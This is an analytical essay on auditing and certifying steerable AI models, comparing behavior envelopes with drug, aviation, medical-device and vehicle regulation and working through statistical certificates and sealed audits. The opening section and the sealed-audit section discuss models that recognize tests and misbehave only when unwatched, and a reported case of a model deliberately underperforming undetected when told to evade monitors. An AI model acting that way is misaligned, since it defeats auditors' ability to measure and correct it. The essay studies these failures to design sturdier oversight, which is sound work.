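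A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. But if it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, the misbehavior is conditional in Dubiński and colleagues' sense. The cue is the absence of anything that looks like a test, which is difficult for an auditor to supply.

If a model suspects a test in a random 41.1% of cases and never misbehaves when it does, only 58.9% of tests provide evidence. The auditor then needs about 5,100 clean tests instead of 2,995 to establish the same limit on the failure rate, which is manageable. But suspicion is probably not random. If the model recognizes exactly the questions on which it would otherwise misbehave, no number of tests will reveal a failure.

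Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. OpenAI measures how often a model reasons about its grading or monitoring by counting the cases where it writes this down, so the count would miss any such reasoning left unwritten. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, it violated security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

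The problem affects steerable models and fixed sets alike, but it also makes comparing settings harder. Apollo's figure is for high reasoning effort, and a model that reasons less may have less opportunity to recognize a test. If the model misbehaves more at low effort, the auditor can't easily tell whether the setting made it less safe or only less likely to recognize the test. Unusual preference weights could also reveal the test. Few customers would ask for 45% harmless, 15% helpful and 40% humor, and a model that has learned what real requests look like might recognize the difference.

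One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor of a steerable assistant could similarly replay customers' conversations at the settings those customers chose, but this would not cover settings that nobody has used yet.

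## How regulators already approve ranges in medicine, aviation and AI

Regulators in other fields routinely approve settings that nobody has used yet. A drug factory can run its equipment anywhere in an approved range, and an airliner can fly at any speed its certificate allows. The equivalent for a steerable model would be a behavior envelope, a declared range of control settings with limits on behavior that must hold throughout that range. For example, a developer might declare that harmlessness always gets at least 20% of the weight and humor at most 40%. The developer would then promise that the model gives dangerous answers in fewer than 0.1% of conversations at every setting in that range.

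The table compares four existing schemes that approve more than one fixed product.

| Scheme | What the company declares | What it must show | What leads to a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design space | Combinations of material properties and process settings | Good product quality throughout the space | Moving outside the space |
| Flight envelope | Combinations of airspeed and load | Enough strength on and inside the boundary | A major design change |
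| Change control plan for medical AI | Specific future changes and the tests for each | That each change passes its tests before release | A change outside the plan, or different tests |
| Operating conditions for automated vehicles | Where and when the vehicle drives itself | A documented argument that it is safe there, backed by tests | A significant change to the approved system |

### Settings for making a drug

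The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017) contains rules that drug regulators in several regions agreed on. It defines a design space as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a company has shown will assure quality. Once a regulator approves the space a company proposes, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally starts a formal review.

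One example in the guideline has two settings for granulation, which turns powder into grains before a machine presses them into tablets. More than 80% of the drug should dissolve in a test, and the range of each setting that achieves this depends on the other setting. For example, the second can be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 when the first is 46, and the first can be anywhere from 43 to 54 when the second is 0.8. The full allowed region has curved edges, but a company can instead declare a rectangle inside it, with the first setting between 44 and 53 and the second between 0 and 1.1. The rectangle gives the factory less flexibility but is easier to follow.

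The developer of a steerable model could narrow its range in the same way. A minimum of 20% harmlessness and a maximum of 40% humor leave 35 of the 66 grid settings for three objectives. Clearing all 35 takes about 229,000 tests, compared with 474,000 for all 66.

Combining ranges that a company found by varying one setting at a time doesn't produce a design space, because settings can interact. This matters for products with many controls. In the earlier example with 3,240 combinations of personality, traits and effort, changing one control at a time from the default covers only 20 of them, and changing every pair of controls adds another 140. An auditor who tested only those would miss faults that appear only when three controls change at once, such as a fault that requires a cynical personality, low warmth and low effort.

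A company must also point out which settings it never varied during development. An audit report on a steerable assistant could do the same for the system prompt, the language of the conversation and anything else the auditor held constant.

Companies and regulators have disagreed about how much regulators should know about movement inside the design space. ISPE's *ICH guideline Q11*, a set of industry comments on a later draft guideline, objected to a suggestion that companies could explain how they would manage such movement after approval. Movement inside the space requires no regulatory action, so the comments objected that the suggestion raised expectations. A regulator would have good reason to ask about movement within a steerable model's range, because if most customers use one part of the range, the evidence for that part matters more than the evidence for the rest.

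### Speeds and loads for an aircraft

An airplane's load factor is the lift on its wings divided by its weight. It is 1 in level flight and rises when the pilot turns or pulls up. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964) requires large airplanes to be strong enough at each combination of airspeed and load factor "on and within the boundaries" of a diagram. The same diagram helps determine the limits pilots must observe.

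Physics explains much of the diagram's shape. A wing's maximum lift rises with the square of the airspeed, so an airplane that stalls at 120 knots in level flight can't reach a load factor of 2.5 below about 190 knots (120 × √2.5 ≈ 190). At lower speeds the wing stalls before it can overload the structure. Engineers can work out which combinations of speed and load factor put the most stress on each part and concentrate on those. The rule for small airplanes, in eCFR's *Structural Loads*, requires applicants to determine the loads at all "critical combinations" on and within the boundary.

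Some rules let testers skip part of a range. The 2010 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations includes a set of flight tests in which testers can fly load factors from −1 to 2.5, or fly only from 0 to 2 and extrapolate. But if the force the pilot needs on the controls comes close to reversing, testers must keep testing from that point to the limit of the full range. An auditor could similarly test more closely spaced settings wherever the failure rate comes near the allowed maximum.

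A flight control system can also pass tests at selected points and still be unsafe. An autopilot needs different settings at different speeds because control surfaces push harder in faster air. In gain scheduling, engineers design a controller for each of several flight conditions and adjust between them as conditions change. The control engineers Jeff Shamma and Michael Athans analyzed this method in the early 1990s and warned that controllers that work at every design point can fail between those points or when conditions change quickly.

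An invented example shows how an autopilot can work at two speeds but fail between them. Suppose it corrects an error in steps, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk, where b is how strongly the control surface acts and k is the controller's gain. At low speed b is 0.25 and k is 4. At high speed b is 4 and k is 0.25. In both cases bk = 1, so one step removes the error. If b and k both change linearly between those speeds, each is 2.125 at the halfway point. There, 1 − bk is about −3.5, so each correction reverses the error and makes it about 3.5 times as large.

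Switching quickly between settings can cause trouble even when each setting works by itself. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y. At setting A, each step replaces x with 2y and sets y to zero. At setting B, each step replaces y with 2x and sets x to zero. If the system stays at either setting, both errors vanish within two steps. If it alternates between A and B, an error can double at every step forever, and no test that holds the setting fixed would find this.

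Shamma and Athans advised letting the scheduling variable change only slowly and choosing one that captures how the aircraft's behavior varies. Preference weights don't necessarily meet either condition. A customer can switch from 80% harmlessness to 80% humor between two messages, and the weights are of little use in predicting the next question. The developer can remove the first problem by fixing the weights for a whole conversation, so that changing them starts a new conversation without the old text.

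### What language models lack

The bending load on a wing rises with the load factor, so a test at a high load gives evidence about lower ones. The closest equivalent for language models is choosing at random among audited models, because the overall harm rate never exceeds that of the worst model. A conditioned or merged model has no such guarantee, and it may behave worst at a setting well inside the range.

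Testing only the boundary, where at least one objective gets no weight, wouldn't necessarily save much work. The boundary includes 30 of the 66 settings on the three-objective grid and 2,877 of the 3,003 settings with six objectives.

Drug companies can estimate results they haven't tested by fitting a surface to their measurements. Jeong and colleagues used a quadratic surface in the same way for merged models, but it overestimated one Gemma mixture's refusal rate by almost 12 percentage points. A regulator who required a 90% refusal rate and trusted the prediction would have approved that mixture, even though its actual rate was below 90%.

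The aviation rule about marginal results has a similar weakness, because it works only if marginal results appear before failure. At the edge of a safety basin, refusals collapse almost at once, so an auditor might see no marginal results. The drug guideline also doesn't require a company to find the edge of failure, the point beyond which quality falls short. For a model whose safety can collapse this suddenly, the distance to that edge is one of the most useful things an auditor could know.

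But demanding a physical theory of language models before approving any range would be too strict, since drug companies don't always have a complete theory of their processes either. Under the guideline, a company can use designed experiments and historical data as support, and the knowledge it has gained matters more than the volume of its data. A formula that repeatedly predicts new measurements could count as such knowledge. On present evidence, that might be enough for a model's average skill or calibration, but not for its refusals. A regulator could let a developer interpolate average skill and calibration but require direct tests of refusals at every setting offered.

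Factories also control their inputs by measuring a material's water content or particle size before using it. Customers can type whatever they want to an AI assistant, so a range of control settings covers only part of what determines the assistant's behavior.

### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI-enabled medical devices in advance, without relying on interpolation. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer submits a three-part plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts.

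One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches nearly as many real cases as the original device. If the retrained version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't claim that it does so without a new submission, because the plan included no test of prediction.

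In another example, a manufacturer changes software that recommends ventilator settings. The change was in its plan, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. That also requires a new submission, so the approval covers the test as well as the change.

When a device is updated many times, it matters which earlier version each update is compared with. If a rule allows each version to be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lose 10 points without breaking it. The alarm example avoids this by comparing every version with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, and the manufacturer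 also compared its results for subgroups of patients with the previous version's results.

These plans are fairly narrow. The FDA recommends that they include only a limited number of specific changes, and the device must keep its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan doesn't let a manufacturer replace the model without restriction. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

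Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are also uncommon. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The public information on 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers couldn't identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans. According to *AEGIS*, companies generally lock medical AI after authorization, so there isn't much experience yet with approving changes in advance.

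A plan of this kind works well for a set of fixed models that grows over time. A developer could declare that it will add specialists trained from the same base model, and that each must pass the same 4,600 tests before release. The regulator would review this procedure once instead of reviewing every specialist from the beginning.

It fits a steerable model less well, because a control makes all its settings available at once and nobody tests each one just before a customer selects it. The FDA faces a similar problem with devices that update themselves or adapt to the patients at each hospital. For automatic updates, it suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. It also asks them to describe what local conditions would justify a change at one site. But it treats automatic updates as an evolving area and recommends that manufacturers discuss them with the agency early.

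### Conditions for driverless vehicles

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its automated driving system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two sets of rules as UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can build into their own regulatory systems.

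The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain and write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its declared conditions. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the safety case in the March 2026 draft links the hazards the manufacturer has identified to its measures against them and its validation of the system. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After launch, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles, reports safety problems to the authorities and uses what it learns to update its list of hazards.

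According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. No fixed list of tests could cover every combination of road, weather and traffic, or every conversation. But relying less on tests leaves more to the regulator's judgment. The first versions of the rules also lack a standard vocabulary for describing the domain, so two manufacturers could both declare "light rain" and mean different things. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists this vocabulary as a topic for future work.

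An operational design domain includes conditions a passenger doesn't choose, such as rain, so it is closer to the content of a conversation than to a control setting. Conversation content also triggered the faults in the models that misbehaved when someone mentioned fish or Python. A behavior envelope might therefore need both a range of weights and a description of the conversations it covers, such as customer service in English. Software can check exactly whether the humor weight is above 40%, but checking whether a conversation has moved from travel plans to medical advice takes another model, which will make mistakes.

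Monitoring after release is also harder for an assistant. A crash is hard to miss, but the developer may never learn of a harmful answer in a private chat. Even with perfect monitoring, evidence about rarely used settings builds up slowly. If customers have 3,000 conversations a day at one setting, a single day without failures supports the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence. At a setting with ten conversations a day, collecting the same evidence takes about 300 days.

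### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as employment and education, as high-risk. These systems have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes has to be, which makes the exemption less certain than an FDA plan.

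Article 43(4) applies this exception to systems that keep learning after release. A steerable model doesn't learn when a customer changes the weights, so choosing a setting probably isn't a modification if the first assessment covered the control. It is harder to say how thoroughly that assessment must examine the range, and Article 43(4) doesn't specify how many settings to test. If the developer later widened the range or added a fourth objective, that could be a substantial modification.

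The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, so none of this is urgent for most companies. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, is dated July 8. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has the following dates.

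| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as those for hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Technical standards are late too. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how companies manage quality.

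An ordinary chat assistant isn't automatically high-risk, but the model behind it may fall under the rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when a provider trains its own model further, the result normally counts as the same model. Five specialist models that a developer trains from its own base model could therefore count as one, just as a steerable model would. Choosing between the two arrangements might have little effect on the developer's legal position, even though it matters a lot to an auditor.

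Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model generally becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Preference training uses far less. Meta reported 184,320 hours on A100 processors for pre-training the Llama 2 model that Lee and colleagues used, while preference training for each of their specialists took about 9.3 hours, or 0.005% of that. Merging models or adding a steering vector takes almost no training. A company could weaken a model's refusals in any of these ways and stay far below the threshold.

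The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should describe the versions of a model they offer and how these differ in risks and safeguards. They may do a lighter assessment of a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed fully. To do so, they must foresee no materially different risk scenarios and know of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The model must also score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of relevant abilities.

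These conditions make sense for risks that come from greater ability, such as help with weapons. They protect less well against a change in a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests. A high-humor specialist could score lower on every benchmark and still refuse fewer of these requests. The condition about known differences helps only if someone has looked for them. Following the Code also gives a company less legal certainty than following an official standard because, as European Parliament Research points out, only official standards create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

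### How much work each arrangement takes

A regulator could approve a fixed set with one file per model, including any the developer adds later. A range needs one larger file. The table uses the earlier test counts, with a 0.1% limit on the failure rate, and assumes that any retraining of a model invalidates its earlier results.

| Event | Five fixed models | One steerable model, 66 settings |
|---|---|---|
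| First approval | 23,000 tests | 474,000 tests |
| A customer wants a new preference | About 4,600 tests for a new model | None, if the setting is already approved |
| The developer changes what counts as humor | About 4,600 tests for the humor specialist | 474,000 tests |
| The developer replaces the base model | 23,000 tests | 474,000 tests |

The fixed set takes less work to approve and repair, but the steerable model takes less work to extend. The steerable model may justify a larger approval file if the developer expects to offer dozens of preferences and rarely retrain. But with five major updates a year, roughly OpenAI's pace with GPT-4o, it would need nearly 2.4 million tests annually, unless the regulator accepted lighter checks after small updates.

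Drug regulators can reduce this burden. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12*, a company that understands its process better may have to report changes to fewer settings, and for some changes it can notify the regulator instead of seeking prior approval. A developer could earn similar relief if its predictions for untested settings held up in several rounds of tests. Statistical certificates could help determine how much evidence this would take.

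The product also has to enforce the approved range by rejecting or rounding any weights outside it, including those that arrive through the programming interface or in a customer's typed text. Software can be stricter about this than an aircraft manual, which relies largely on the pilot to obey it. The developer's own staff also need limits, since the Grok failure came after xAI itself changed the model's instructions, apparently without testing the change. A regulator could require a log of every change to the control and to the standing instructions, and compare it with the approved file.

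## Statistical certificates for a range of AI behavior

A statistical certificate is a claim that a system's failure rate on some set of inputs is below a limit, together with the chance that the claim is wrong. In the simplest case, a system that passes 2,995 random tests without a failure can be certified to fail less than 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence. To approve a behavior envelope, a regulator needs such a claim for every setting customers can choose.

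### Deciding what to certify

Laws such as the EU AI Act require companies to assess risks before release but don't set an acceptable failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that, before the developer tests the system, a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability and a region of input variation. This region might cover typing errors, rephrasing and changes in formatting. Levy and Perl cite work in which trivial changes to prompts made leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

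The testing method, RoMA, makes many random variations of one input within the region. For each variation, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that a random variation pushes the score past a chosen threshold. An extension, gRoMA, does this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is within the authority's limit. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model's parameters.

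RoMA uses a normal curve to estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in the sample, but the scores have to fit that curve. They often didn't fit when researchers changed random characters in sentences given to language models. The estimates were still close where an exact count was possible, such as 94.44% robustness against a true 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the 0.1% limit in the assistant example. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the region until the scores look normally distributed, but the certificate might then cover the inputs that suit the method instead of the ones customers write.

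The method also needs many samples because of its margin of error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality works for any average of numbers between 0 and 1 but gives very loose bounds for rare events. To establish a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the method needs ln(20)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million, sampled inputs, even if every estimate is zero. With simple pass-or-fail tests, 2,995 samples are enough if they all pass.

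A failure rate also depends on what people ask. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, ties each claim to a declared mix of uses and to one exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory. The auditor draws test cases in the declared proportions and calculates an exact upper bound on the failure rate from the number of failures. The claim expires after the system has handled a set number of tasks, or earlier if the configuration changes or a monitor raises an alarm.

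A developer could cheat by declaring an easy mix. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of health questions and 0.05% of everything else. If 10% of real questions are about health, the overall failure rate is 0.145%, which is over the limit. If the developer declares only 2%, the rate in the audit is 0.069%. deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one. In simulations without a penalty, where the true failure rate was over the limit and developers chose the most profitable mix, 45.7% of audits wrongly approved the system. With a strong penalty, about 0.2% did, the same as with honest declarations. All of deVadoss's evidence comes from simulations like these.

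### Accepting many settings at once

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for auditing a control with many settings, which neither proposal is designed for. The auditor lists the candidate settings and presumes each one unsafe until the tests show otherwise. For each setting, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of results at least this good if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. The auditor accepts every setting whose p-value is at most 0.05 divided by the number of candidates, which splits the error allowance in the same way as the earlier test counts. The chance that any accepted setting has a failure rate above the limit is then at most 5%.

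Because the guarantee covers all accepted settings together, the developer can look at the results and offer only the most popular or useful of those settings. The method doesn't assume that neighboring settings behave alike. Results at different settings can also depend on each other, so the auditor can ask the same questions at every setting. But those questions must be a random sample from the same distribution as the questions asked in actual use.

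Dividing the error allowance is wasteful if the auditor has a good idea of which settings are safe. In fixed-sequence testing, the auditor puts the settings in order beforehand, perhaps from most to least harmless. The auditor tests them in that order, each with the full 5% allowance, and stops at the first one that fails. To accept any unsafe setting, the auditor must wrongly pass the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But if a safe setting fails by bad luck, the auditor can't accept any setting after it.

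Auditors watch the results as they come in, and may want to stop early or concentrate on a suspicious setting. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because an auditor who keeps testing until the p-value drops below 0.05 will accept unsafe settings more than 5% of the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a version of Learn then Test that solves this problem by treating each test as a bet.

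The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the setting is safe. Each test multiplies the stake by

1 + μ(α − L),

where α is the limit on the failure rate, L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the bet. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore accept the setting as soon as the stake reaches 20, however many times anyone has looked at the results.

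With a limit of 0.1% and μ = 0.5, a clean test multiplies the stake by 1.0005 and a failure cuts it roughly in half. The stake reaches 20 after about 6,000 clean tests, and each failure adds about 1,400 to that number. With the largest possible bet, a clean run takes 2,995 tests, but a single failure reduces the stake to zero. Each setting has its own stake, which doesn't change while the auditor tests other settings, so the auditor can use all earlier results to decide what to test next. For 36 settings, each stake has to reach 36 × 20 = 720.

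### Estimating what a control can do

A certificate might also need to say whether the control does anything useful. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the reachable set, meaning the outputs that some control input can produce from a given starting conversation. They draw control inputs at random, run the model, and sort the outputs into N bins, such as ten levels of humor. To find every bin that receives at least a share p of the outputs, with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

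max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With ten bins, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 528 samples. To cover many starting conversations, they repeat the procedure from a randomly chosen set and keep only the bins that every conversation in the set reached.

In one experiment, researchers asked three small language models for text at formality levels from 0 to 1 and gave the models feedback over five turns. The target was to reach every level from at least 90% of starting conversations. None of the models managed this without examples in the prompt, but two did with five examples. A model that can reach every level may still not produce the one requested. In a single turn without examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

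An auditor could use the same method with two bins, harmful and harmless. For p = 0.1%, this requires 3,688 samples, using the usual formula for clean tests but splitting the error allowance between the two bins. If no harmful output appears, the auditor can conclude that harm is rare under the sampled inputs, but not that it's impossible to elicit. The test would almost certainly miss an attack that works once in a million random tries.

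In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) build on this work by treating a language model as a set of nested control systems, with the conversation as the outermost one. They suggest that regulators adopt such certificates and describe them as "independent of any particular prompt distribution". That description is too strong for reachability estimates. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the inputs and starting conversations the tester chose to sample from.

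### Searching for the edge of the acceptable range

If a product has thousands of settings, an auditor may want to find the edge of the acceptable range without testing every one. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the result at each untested setting and how uncertain that estimate is. These estimates rest on the assumption that nearby settings give similar results.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) find the conditions in which vehicle detectors work well enough. They vary three factors, such as fog, low light and rain, over nine levels each, which gives 729 combinations. After each test, their method selects the next combination to test, the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about which others pass. It stopped after about 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most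 5% of the combinations that passed and at most 5% of those that failed. In each of the other two runs, it missed one failing combination, which exceeded 5% because the detector failed in only six combinations in one run and thirteen in the other.

An auditor of an AI assistant would most want to find a small region of failure like that. Rare harm is also harder to search for than poor detection. Each weather test ran the detector on 7,481 labeled images, which gave a precise score, while an auditor needs thousands of conversations to learn much about a 0.1% failure rate at one setting. The results also don't carry over between models. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 0.95% when they used the detector's own boundary. A developer who retrains a steerable model would have to repeat the search.

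The main weakness is the assumption that nearby settings produce similar behavior. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) explains that this kind of search needs a function that is at least continuous. In the safety-basin experiments, refusals disappeared almost at once, a change that the search might be unable to distinguish from a discontinuity. For steered language models, *BOReFT* (2026) proves that each measurement remains unbiased even when earlier results determine which setting is tested next, but guarantees about the search as a whole require further assumptions.

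An auditor can still use a search to propose a range and then certify that range with new tests. The table compares how the methods handle tests that depend on earlier results.

| Method | What it establishes | If the auditor adapts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| RoMA and gRoMA | Failure rate under random variations of the input | A region chosen after seeing results needs new samples |
| Conformance claim | Failure rate under a declared mix of uses | The approval test needs a fixed plan, but monitoring can stop at any time |
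| Learn then Test | A limit that holds at every accepted setting | The guarantee fails, though the developer can choose freely among accepted settings |
| Learn then Test with bets | The same limit | The guarantee holds |
| GenCtrl | Outputs that the control produces fairly often | The guarantee fails, because inputs must be random |
| Gaussian process search | A likely edge of the acceptable range | Adapting is the purpose, but any guarantee depends on smoothness |

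### A certificate for the three-objective assistant

Suppose a developer wants approval for every grid setting of the three-objective assistant with a harmlessness weight of at least 0.3. With steps of 0.1, 36 of the 66 settings qualify. Under Learn then Test, each of the 36 gets an error allowance of 0.05/36 and must pass 6,576 tests without a failure, or about 237,000 tests in all. If every setting passes, the regulator can be 95% confident that all 36 have failure rates below 0.1% for questions from the declared mix.

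If the product accepts only those 36 settings, the certificate needs no assumption about the settings between them, and the steerable model can be treated as 36 fixed models. This audit takes half as many tests as auditing the full triangle, but about ten times as many as auditing the five fixed assistants.

However, 237,000 tests is the bare minimum, and a good model would probably fail an audit of that size. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01% at every setting, a tenth of the allowed rate. Each setting then has a 52% chance of getting through its 6,576 tests without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that all 36 settings pass is about one in 20 billion. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all five fixed assistants pass is about 10%.

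The auditor can fix this by running more tests and allowing a few failures. With 16,000 tests per setting, the auditor can allow up to five failures at each setting and still certify the 0.1% limit. The same good model would then have about an 80% chance of passing at all 36 settings, but the total rises to 576,000 tests.

If the product also allows any setting between the 36, the certificate has to assume a limit on how fast the failure rate can change. Under the earlier assumption of at most 0.1 percentage points per ten points of weight, the failure rate at each grid setting again has to be below 0.033%. Showing this takes about 710,000 tests in total, even if none fails. The ToxiGen results for blended models show how wrong such an assumption could be.

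The developer can avoid the assumption by choosing at random between approved settings, as with the mixtures of specialists. A request for 45% harmless, 15% helpful and 40% humor would get either 40/20/40 or 50/10/40 for the whole conversation, with equal probability.

| What the product accepts | Tests | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 36 settings | 237,000 | No failures allowed |
| Only the 36 settings, tested in a fixed order | 108,000 | Approval stops at the first setting with a failure |
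| Only the 36 settings, with up to five failures each | 576,000 | None |
| Everything between them, by a random draw | As for the 36 settings | One draw per conversation |
| Everything between them, run directly | 710,000 | No failures, and a known limit on how fast the failure rate changes |

### What else the certificate must contain

The certificate should identify the exact configuration, including the text that introduces the weights, and who enforces the approved range. deVadoss suggests that the platform hosting the model, not the developer, check that the configuration still matches the certificate. This would make it harder for the developer to change the configuration quietly.

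Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a different kind of enforcement, which works inside the model. A sensor estimates some feature, such as negativity, from the activations at each layer. If the estimate leaves a permitted band, a controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate back. This keeps the sensor's reading within the band, but whether the text stays within it depends on the sensor's accuracy. An auditor would have to test the model with the controller switched on, because the controller is part of the configuration.

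The tests above also keep one setting for the whole conversation. With 36 settings, a single switch from one to another can happen in 1,260 ways. Certifying each of these separately would take almost 13 million tests, even without accounting for when in the conversation the switch happens. Starting a new conversation whenever the weights change avoids the problem. If the developer wants to allow switching, the auditor can test random sequences of settings, but the result is only an average over those sequences.

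Customers can also type text that imitates the control line, such as "Be 5% harmless". A filter can remove exact copies but probably not every paraphrase, so the auditor should repeat the tests with imitations in the customer's messages. If each of the 36 settings needs a separate guarantee with and without imitations, the minimum number of tests rises from 237,000 to about 523,000.

After release, betting can also be used to monitor the assistant, but the stake now grows when the assistant fails. Suppose the stake starts at 1, each failure multiplies it by 10, each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.991, and an alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. Two failures among the first 180 or so graded conversations would set off the alarm. If the failure rate stays at or below 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

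Monitors are better at catching large changes than small ones. In deVadoss's simulations, with a limit of 5%, a jump in the failure rate from 2% to 20% triggered the alarm after 55 tasks on average. A rise to 8% triggered it within the next 1,000 tasks in only 45% of runs.

The certificate should list in advance the events that end it: an alarm, a change to the configuration, the system accepting a setting outside the certified range, or the expiry date. It also has to specify what customers get instead. deVadoss shows that counting only the system's failures always favors withdrawal if the replacement fails less often, even when the replacement is slow or expensive. Withdrawal reduces total losses only if the replacement's added delay and expense per task are smaller than the losses from the failures it prevents. A steerable assistant may have a replacement that adds little delay or expense,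 because the developer can block one setting and send its customers to a neighboring one. But all settings share parameters, so a failure at one is a reason to retest the others.

Renewals need an error allowance too. If each new version gets a fresh 5% allowance, the chance of at least one wrong approval grows over the years. In deVadoss's simulation of 24 renewals, 23% of runs had at least one wrong approval when the unacceptable versions were exactly at the limit. Halving the allowance at each renewal prevents this growth, but with the number of tests fixed at 400, only 21% of acceptable versions were approved. The auditor can make halving more practical by adding tests. For the assistant, each halving adds only about 700 clean tests per setting, or 25,000 in all.

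### When test questions differ from real use

The main objection to all these certificates is that real customers' requests differ from test questions, and attackers' requests certainly do. The proposals address this fairly well for ordinary customers. deVadoss's penalty gives developers a reason to declare the real mix of uses, and a sealed audit draws its tests from real conversations. The auditor picks the conversations at random before they happen and publishes an encrypted record of the choice. Independent graders judge the conversations afterward, and the auditor then opens the record to prove that nobody changed the selection.

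A sealed audit also helps with models that recognize tests, because nothing distinguishes the chosen conversations from the rest. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system had a true failure rate of 6%, above the limit of 5%. It recognized every question in an ordinary audit and failed 60% less often on them. It passed the ordinary audit 74% of the time and the sealed audit 0.2% of the time.

But a sealed audit can begin only after customers have started using the product, and it produces little evidence about unpopular settings. If 1% of conversations use a certain setting, the auditor needs about 658,000 randomly chosen conversations to get 6,576 at that setting. An audit of the overall failure rate can miss a high rate in such a small group. In another of deVadoss's examples, a group making up 1% of cases failed at three times the limit, yet the system would almost certainly have passed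 an audit of 1,600 cases. A regulator could grant provisional approval based on ordinary tests, then use sealed audits to confirm it for the settings customers choose. Someone also has to read private conversations to grade them, and sealing the audit is useless if the developer controls the grading.

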